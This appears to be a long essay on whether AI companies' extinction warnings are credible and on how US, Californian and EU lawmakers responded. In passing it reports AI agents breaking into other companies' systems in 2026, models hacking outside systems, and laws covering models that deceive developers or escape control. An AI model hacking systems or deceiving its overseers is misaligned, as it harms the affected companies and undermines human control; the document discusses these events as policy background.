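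Speaking against one's interest doesn't always persuade people. Wood reasoned that if a position is extreme enough, listeners will not believe the facts led anyone to it, whatever the speaker had to lose. Many people may react this way to the claim that AI could kill everyone within a decade. A speaker with an obvious interest can also be fairly persuasive. In a 1968 experiment that Wood cites, speakers who said what readers expected of them lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers the readers knew nothing about.

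A later experiment compared biased speakers with reluctant ones, who gave evidence against their own side, and objective ones, who had no side. The reluctant and objective speakers were both more persuasive than the biased ones and did not differ significantly from each other. An independent evaluator with access to a company's models might therefore persuade people as well as the company's chief executive could, without raising the suspicion that the warning was meant to help the company sell shares.

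### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk only if it is free to make, does not commit the speaker to anything, and cannot be verified by an outsider such as a court. A forecast that AI may cause extinction comes close to meeting this definition, although the speaker can lose some customers by making it.

A warning can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, provided the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A pilot gives up nothing by announcing turbulence, but passengers fasten their seat belts because the pilot doesn't want anyone to get hurt either. AI executives presumably want to stay alive as much as everyone else does, but their interests differ from the public's on who should build AI and profit from it. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to an executive's claim that AI is dangerous than to his claim that his company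 is the right one to build it.

A costly signal works even when the sender and the audience have conflicting interests, provided it costs more for a sender who is bluffing. Suppose that 5% of one carmaker's cars and 40% of another's break down within three years, and that each repair costs $2,000. A free-repair warranty would cost the first company an average of $100 a car and the second $800. If buyers will pay $500 extra for a car with a warranty, only the first company gains by offering one. Buyers can therefore infer from the warranty that the cars are reliable, which they could not infer from a slogan.

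Spending money on a warning does not by itself show that a company is sincere. A $10 million advertisement about the dangers of AI would cost a frightened company and a cynical one the same amount, and the cynical one might expect to earn the money back.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a warning should change a listener's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people start with a 10% belief that a certain kind of product is gravely dangerous. A company that makes a dangerous product warns the public 30% of the time, because most companies would rather keep quiet. A company whose product is safe warns only 2% of the time, because a false alarm would drive away customers for nothing. If $D$ means that the product is dangerous and $W$ means that the company warns, then

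$$P(D \mid W) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.030}{0.048} \approx 63\%$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 make dangerous products, and 30 of those companies give a warning. The other 900 make safe products, and 18 of them give a warning. So 30 of the 48 warnings are true.

Now suppose that warnings also attract investors and press coverage, so companies with safe products warn 20% of the time:

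$$P(D \mid W) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.030}{0.210} \approx 14\%$$

There are still 30 true warnings, but there are now also 180 false ones. The companies with dangerous products are as honest as before, but they are harder to believe because other companies now find it useful to give the same warnings.

Much of the disagreement about AI developers' warnings is about how likely a company is to warn of a harmless technology. People who think such a warning would ruin a company should find the developers very convincing, but the warnings should hardly change the minds of those who agree with Serazio that alarm is also advertising.

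### Why deny through someone else?

The same rule explains why a company gains little by denying a danger in its own name. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of calling its product safe if it is dangerous and a 99% chance if it is not. Someone who thought the danger was 10% likely should lower that to about 9.6% after hearing the denial. The change is small because nearly every company would deny the danger, whether or not it was real.

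A scientist who seems to have no stake in the matter is far more useful. If such a scientist would say "there is no danger" 20% of the time when there is a danger and 90% of the time when there isn't, hearing the statement lowers a listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 2.4%.

| What people hear (invented numbers) | How often, if the product is dangerous | How often, if it is safe | Belief in the danger afterwards |
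|---|---|---|---|
| The maker warns, and warnings lose sales | 30% | 2% | 63% |
| The maker warns, and warnings also sell | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| The maker denies the danger | 95% | 99% | 9.6% |
| An apparently independent scientist denies it | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |

This fits the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan to recruit scientists whom the public did not already associate with the climate debate. The method depends on hiding the scientists' ties to oil companies. Readers who knew that a scientist worked for them and would have said the same thing regardless should have treated the scientist's denial like a company's.

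Advertisers have long understood that people are more easily persuaded by someone who seems to have nothing to gain. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes agencies that pay writers to pose as delighted customers online and make typing errors on purpose.

A company's warning may eventually have some influence even on readers who distrust the company. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. For example, an article in favour of selling antihistamines without a prescription was attributed to either a medical journal or a popular magazine. At first, people discounted the articles from untrustworthy sources. Weeks later, they tended to remember the argument but no longer connected it with its source, and the gap in persuasiveness between the two kinds of source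 closed.

In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, people remember a message after forgetting why they distrusted it, though later experiments have not always found this. Where the effect does occur, a reader who scoffed at a Mobil advertorial might recall a month later only that there was some doubt about climate change. The effect could also increase concern about AI, if people dismiss an executive's warning as a sales pitch but later remember that AI might kill them.

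### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

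Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

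The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.

The results for immediate harms were mixed:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
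|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is needed because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, about three tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

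Only the 0.42-point fall supports the critics, and the third experiment did not replicate it. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured ratings, which can all rise together. But parliamentary time and front-page space are limited, so extinction could still displace other subjects there.

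### Who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not who delivered it, so their results can't show whether people believe Sam Altman more or less than they would a professor.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, comes a little closer to testing whether a maker's warning persuades people. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose warning dealt mainly with other technologies. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. The passages also differed in their arguments, so if one changed more minds, the reason could have been its author or its argument. AI experts may also react differently from the public.

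*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) questioned people before and after they read a packet of articles. One group's packet stressed severe, large-scale risks from AI. The other packets differed in whether they described AI in human terms and in the kind of AI they covered. The study again did not vary the speaker.

People can change their minds after a longer discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The less people already knew about the subject, the more their estimates tended to rise. But an audience that starts at 50% is far more worried than the public, and people who attend a talk on the subject are probably willing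 to take the idea seriously.

Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment, which would give everyone the same warning and change only its stated source. Researchers would tell one group that the warning came from an AI company's chief executive, another that it came from an employee who had resigned, and a third that it came from an academic with no connection to the industry. It would also help to tell some participants that the company was about to sell shares. Until someone does this, the evidence that a maker's warning is especially persuasive, or especially suspect, comes from experiments about criminals and small-town mayors.

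### How many people fear extinction?

Poll results vary widely depending on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from just before the summer's attacks by AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared in the weeks after Coxon resigned. YouGov asked about technology in general.

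| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that some technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

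These figures don't have to conflict. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully tell one pollster that it is unlikely, a second that the risk is moderate, and a third that they are concerned. The same person would sound relaxed in a headline based on the first answer and terrified in one based on the third.

In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll from that September to mean that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims about their technology. They may well have, but people had also just heard about AI agents attacking real companies, and many had been worried for years.

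Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series of comparable figures. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% up to June 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the extinction statement in May 2023, so either could have contributed to the rise. Concern did not fall when Altman and Dario Amodei became more optimistic over the following year and a half, so it doesn't seem to follow executives' speeches very closely.

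Other polls recorded growing unease before September 2026. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

### Did the September warnings change anything?

In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, June 2026). In October, after Coxon, Amodei and Altman had all spoken out, 64% told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

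The two polls are hard to compare, so they do not show that the warnings had no effect. Sixteen per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among Pew respondents who picked a speed, 75% said AI was moving too quickly. By that measure concern fell, which seems unlikely after the events of September. The difference probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question. A better test would be an extinction question that one pollster asked in the same words in August and October.

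Most Americans wanted slower development before AI executives asked for it. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such policies, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety if nobody mentioned the drawbacks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring.

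### Belief without urgency

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the message. They argue that communication about existential risk has not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect a story about the end of humanity with their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health.

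Their argument dates from November 2025, before the attacks and resignations of 2026, but later polls mostly agree with it. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry about AI was a line of self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about it keeping AI under human control. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people in that university's September poll were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

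Voters can rationally rank extinction below the cost of living if they doubt that their vote could change anything, or if they tell a pollster that extinction is likely without really believing it. This ranking is convenient for an AI company, which can frighten a quarter of the electorate without many of those voters making AI regulation a condition of their vote.

### Do people trust the companies?

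Many people seem to believe the warning without trusting the companies that give it. In Pew's February survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Most Americans want the government to keep AI under control, but an even larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

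Capital Brief describes the founders of AI companies as baffled when people take their warnings at face value. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a British campaign against the AI industry, Jones (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, arguing that executives have raised so many alarms that the public no longer knows what to believe. According to Jones, people suspect that executives call for regulation to hold back competitors, and wonder whether a predicted catastrophe means a share sale is coming.

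The polls fit Capital Brief's account better on the danger, since people who had stopped listening would be unlikely to say they were concerned about human survival. The polls fit Jones's account better on trust. Both could be right, because people who believe a company's warning about its own product have a reason to distrust the company.

It is unclear whether the warnings caused the distrust. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, particularly among young adults, who had become more sceptical about how businesses use AI and how it will affect jobs. Young people who can't find work have a reason to distrust AI companies that is unrelated to extinction.

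### Learning that a company hid what it knew

Exxon's memos have an advantage over any press release because nobody wrote them for the public. Macmillan's textbook describes a 1962 experiment in which people listened to two graduate students talking in the next room. Listeners were more likely to be persuaded if they thought the students were unaware of them, presumably because the students could not then have been performing for them. Reading a leaked memo is a little like overhearing such a conversation. Roger Cohen had no reason to exaggerate the scientific consensus on warming to a colleague at Exxon, which is partly why his 1982 letter is convincing.

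The Exxon revelations could persuade a reader that Exxon is untrustworthy. They could also persuade a reader that warming must be real, since even an oil company accepted it in private. There is little direct evidence of how far they have done either. Comparing people who have heard of "Exxon Knew" with people who haven't would not measure their effect, because those who already dislike oil companies are more likely to have followed the story. Researchers would have to show the documents to a randomly chosen group.

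A related experiment suggests that exposing a deception can weaken it. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker told some participants how the tobacco industry had used apparent experts to make scientists look divided. They then showed them a petition against the scientific consensus on warming, with thousands of signatures. The petition largely failed to sway these participants, but they had learned about the technique just beforehand. Most people who read Mobil's advertorials in 1997 didn't find out what the industry knew until almost 20 years later, if ever.

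Coxon's account of what AI executives say in private has some of the same appeal as a leaked memo, but the public has to trust that Coxon reported it accurately.

### Warning while building

People judge advice partly by whether the adviser follows it. In two large online surveys, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had people read advice on saving energy from a climate researcher (*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, 2016). Those who also read that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found the advice much less credible and were less willing to follow it, even if they thought climate change was important.

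The researcher's habits had no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but people may have reasoned that someone who really feared warming would fly less. Many similarly infer that AI executives who really feared the technology would stop building it, which is a sensible inference if stopping would do any good. A scientist could reply that the plane would have taken off anyway, much as AI developers argue that someone else would build the technology.

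Bayes' rule can show how much depends on that argument. Return to the first invented example, in which a company's warning raised belief in the danger to about 63%, or odds of 5 to 3. The company then carries on building. Suppose a company with a safe product would always carry on. If competition is so fierce that a company with a dangerous product would also carry on 70% of the time, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{5}{3} \times \frac{0.7}{1} \approx 1.17, \quad \text{or a belief of about 54\%}$$

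But if a company that knew its product was dangerous would carry on only 10% of the time, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{5}{3} \times \frac{0.1}{1} \approx 0.17, \quad \text{or a belief of about 14\%}$$

Two people can therefore hear the same warning, see the same company keep building, and reasonably differ widely on how much to believe the warning. Someone who accepts that the companies are trapped in a race will lose little confidence in it, while someone who thinks the companies could simply stop will conclude that they probably don't mean it. Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment in which they tell people about an AI company's warning and vary whether those people also learn that the company is still building.

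A company can regain some credibility by doing something that an unworried company probably wouldn't do, as OpenAI may have done with its pauses.

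## What have governments done with the developers' warnings?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his company. He wanted a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems and to take the licence away from any developer that broke the rules. Developers would have to test whether a model could escape their control and copy itself to other computers, and independent experts would audit them. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

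Congress did not create the agency, although Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for one that September. In July, President Biden had already got seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to promise to test their models before releasing them. In October he ordered developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The order was binding, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

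### Altman changes his mind

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, who chaired it, asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe and made companies get approval before releasing AI. Altman called that "disastrous". He asked for a single light-touch federal framework, saying he could not see how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of state rules.

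A licence is a form of prior approval, so this was close to the opposite of what he had wanted two years earlier. He had some reason to reconsider, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best, which made delaying American companies look more damaging. But a Chinese competitor does not make an uncontrollable model safer, and OpenAI also had far more to lose from a slow regulator than in 2023.

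Trump later adopted a much weaker version of the idea. His executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Companies can decline, and officials have no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), whereas Altman's 2023 plan would have let them refuse a licence.

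### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had heard of OpenAI. The draft put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers then had to decide how to regulate general-purpose models, which can be used for high-risk tasks like screening applicants and low-risk ones like writing poems.

OpenAI lobbied against treating such models as high-risk in themselves. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022 and obtained by *Time* magazine, the company wrote that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The claim was sensible for GPT-3, a fairly weak model whose dangers depended mostly on how people used it. It is harder to reconcile with Altman's warnings about superhuman AI, where the danger comes from the model itself.

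The most serious threat to the rules came from Europe's own AI industry. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of detailed legal duties. Mistral, a promising young French developer, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied their governments, which did not want to burden them while they were trying to catch up with American developers.

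The final law kept binding duties for the largest models. Developers must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 200 billion values, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union would regulate it as a systemic risk. California, which sets its threshold at $10^{26}$, would not count it as a frontier model.

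The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how companies can meet these duties. The code lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that break the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

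Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen praised the voluntary American promises seconds after repeating the extinction warning in September 2023. But the EU AI Act ended up with legal duties that cover loss of control, which complicates the argument that talk of extinction weakened it. The warnings may have helped to keep those duties in, although lawmakers had been working on rules for general-purpose models before the executives signed any warning.

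### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener wrote a bill, SB 1047, that would have turned several of the companies' voluntary promises into law. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose violation led to serious harm or an imminent threat to the public. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which is at least $10 million for a model covered by the bill.

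OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company that did business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving the state. He agreed that Congress should act but doubted that it would.

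Some of the objections were stronger than Kwon's. Meta gives away models that anyone can modify, and it feared being held responsible for what strangers did with them. Lawmakers partly addressed this by making anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. Anthropic objected to an early version of the bill that let the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Nobody yet knew the best way to make advanced AI safe, so Anthropic thought officials might lock in the wrong methods and preferred to hold companies responsible for bad outcomes.

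Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk supported the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when legislators proposed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Obsolete Newsletter says that he caved to pressure from politicians and industry, and that few of the companies' arguments stood up to scrutiny. Newsom's own explanation was that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

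Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a law with the same $10^{26}$ threshold as SB 1047, which casts doubt on that explanation. The new law did not require annual audits, nor did it require developers to be able to shut a model down.

### What SB 53 requires

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Newsom's academic advisers recommended more transparency, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their advice. The law took effect in January 2026.

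Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also provide the state with summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers might not qualify if it hurt no one, so the law could miss some of the incidents that most alarmed people in 2026.

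SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with these risks. Developers may not punish them for warning the state, the federal government or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. The law does not protect an employee who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

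Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. A testing agreement would not have given employees any protection, though avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim. Meta called the finished law a step in the right direction.

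The developers' warnings therefore helped produce a binding law, but it mostly requires companies to describe their precautions, and it leaves them to decide how strong those precautions should be.

### Fifty sets of rules

Many people in the AI industry want Congress to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the provision as "far too blunt an instrument". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

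Before that vote, senators heard mainly from governors who wanted to keep their powers, and from people worried about children's safety and about AI copying musicians' voices. States kept the power to regulate extreme risks largely because voters cared about more familiar risks, and fear of extinction had little to do with the result.

Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*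 (2026).

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in Congress that would override state laws about AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The bill would probably override much of SB 53. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

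Developers are right that 50 incompatible laws would be a nuisance, and more so for a start-up than for Google, but the few state laws about catastrophic risk are not very hard to reconcile. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, so a company that met New York's deadline would normally meet California's too. A national law would be simpler still, but an order to stop enforcing state laws would not provide one unless Congress passed a replacement.

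### Money on both sides

The industry's disagreements led to heavy spending in the 2026 midterm elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe the two networks of super PACs that spent most of the AI money. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

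| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Some of its backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

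Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not represent OpenAI's official position. He helped fund a campaign against politicians who wanted to regulate AI, but in November 2026 he was calling for limits on how capable AI may become, which are much stricter than the rules those politicians wanted. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the campaign aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed for state regulation.

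Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit connected with Public First on condition that the group spend none of it on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

Bores was the obvious target because he had co-written the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June. Sledge calculated from election filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores came second, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share the group's views.

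After that, it became more cautious. Shortly before polling day, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone on closely contested general-election races. The largest of these sums was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

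Their opponents also had money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cited estimates that the advertisements cost $60 million. It had found only two such advertisements in the elections from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wanted Democrats to win, so it had an interest in making the message look popular. Most of the advertisements it describes were about the cost of living, data centres or corruption. Some warned about AI's dangers, but extinction was not the main theme.

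### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump brought together the heads of the AI industry to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list of signatories.

The document is one page long. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Amodei signed the document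 but told reporters it was only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws.

It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
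| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring those controls up to a minimum internal standard | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for independent board members to meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The last promise is only to "aim" for a meeting. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Accountants who audit companies have the same problem, but the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited and punishes fraudulent audits.

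The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are a response to the summer's break-ins and would help contain a dangerous model, but the companies have not promised to slow down or stop at any level of capability.

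The Accord gives its signatories some reason to trust each other, because all have accepted the same dates. But developers are racing each other, so a promise helps only if a developer that breaks it faces consequences. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor with enough access might have noticed those warnings, but could not have made the executives act on them.

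### Why are there so few binding rules?

| Policy | Result | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, 2023 | Nothing | Congress never agreed on a remedy; later, competition with China |
| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | Binding, then revoked | A new president who preferred less regulation |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Some governments wanted to protect their own AI companies |
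| SB 1047, 2024 | Nothing | Lobbying and disagreement over the remedy |
| SB 53, 2025 | Binding, mostly about disclosure | The same, which left it weaker than SB 1047 |
| Review before release, June 2026 | Voluntary | Trump's wish to keep development fast |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary | The same |

Disbelief in the warnings explains less of governments' response than one might expect. Newsom accepted the warning even as he vetoed the bill, writing in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". The Trump administration has sounded more dismissive, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But in June 2026 the same administration asked to see models before their release, which suggests that its officials did not think the danger was imaginary.

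Competition with China matters most in Washington. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Trump wants rapid development to keep the country ahead, although he has said he is open to more guardrails. Competition is some reason to oppose rules that would delay American models for months, but very little reason to oppose requiring developers to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, which would hardly slow them down.

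The effect of lobbying is harder to measure, because companies tend to lobby hardest on questions that were already close. Lobbying probably helped defeat SB 1047 after the legislature had passed it. But the industry lost 99 to 1 in the Senate when it asked for too much, and its spending did not produce a Congress that favored it.

Some disagreement over remedies is honest. Developers do not know how to make a superintelligence safe, so they cannot tell lawmakers which precautions to require. A strict rule written in 2023 might have forced companies to spend money on the wrong tests. Audits, incident reports and protection for employees are better requirements because they would be useful whichever safety methods turn out to work. This makes it harder to excuse OpenAI for trying to weaken audit proposals in Massachusetts and other states while its chief scientist was calling for compulsory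 outside audits.

### Disputing the problem and disputing the rule

The oil industry told lawmakers that climate change might not be real, whereas AI developers usually agree that AI poses risks but object to particular bills. This should make legislators' work easier, because they can discuss what to do about the danger without first waiting years for proof that it exists.

The two industries' practical results have been more alike than their arguments. In 1993 the Global Climate Coalition lobbied for voluntary measures on emissions and got them, and in 2026 AI developers got a voluntary accord. Companies can also object to a remedy for longer than they can deny a problem. Evidence eventually made it embarrassing to deny global warming, but a company can always say it supports regulation while opposing each specific proposal. The only good test of that claim is whether the company ever names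 a binding rule it would accept and then helps to pass it.

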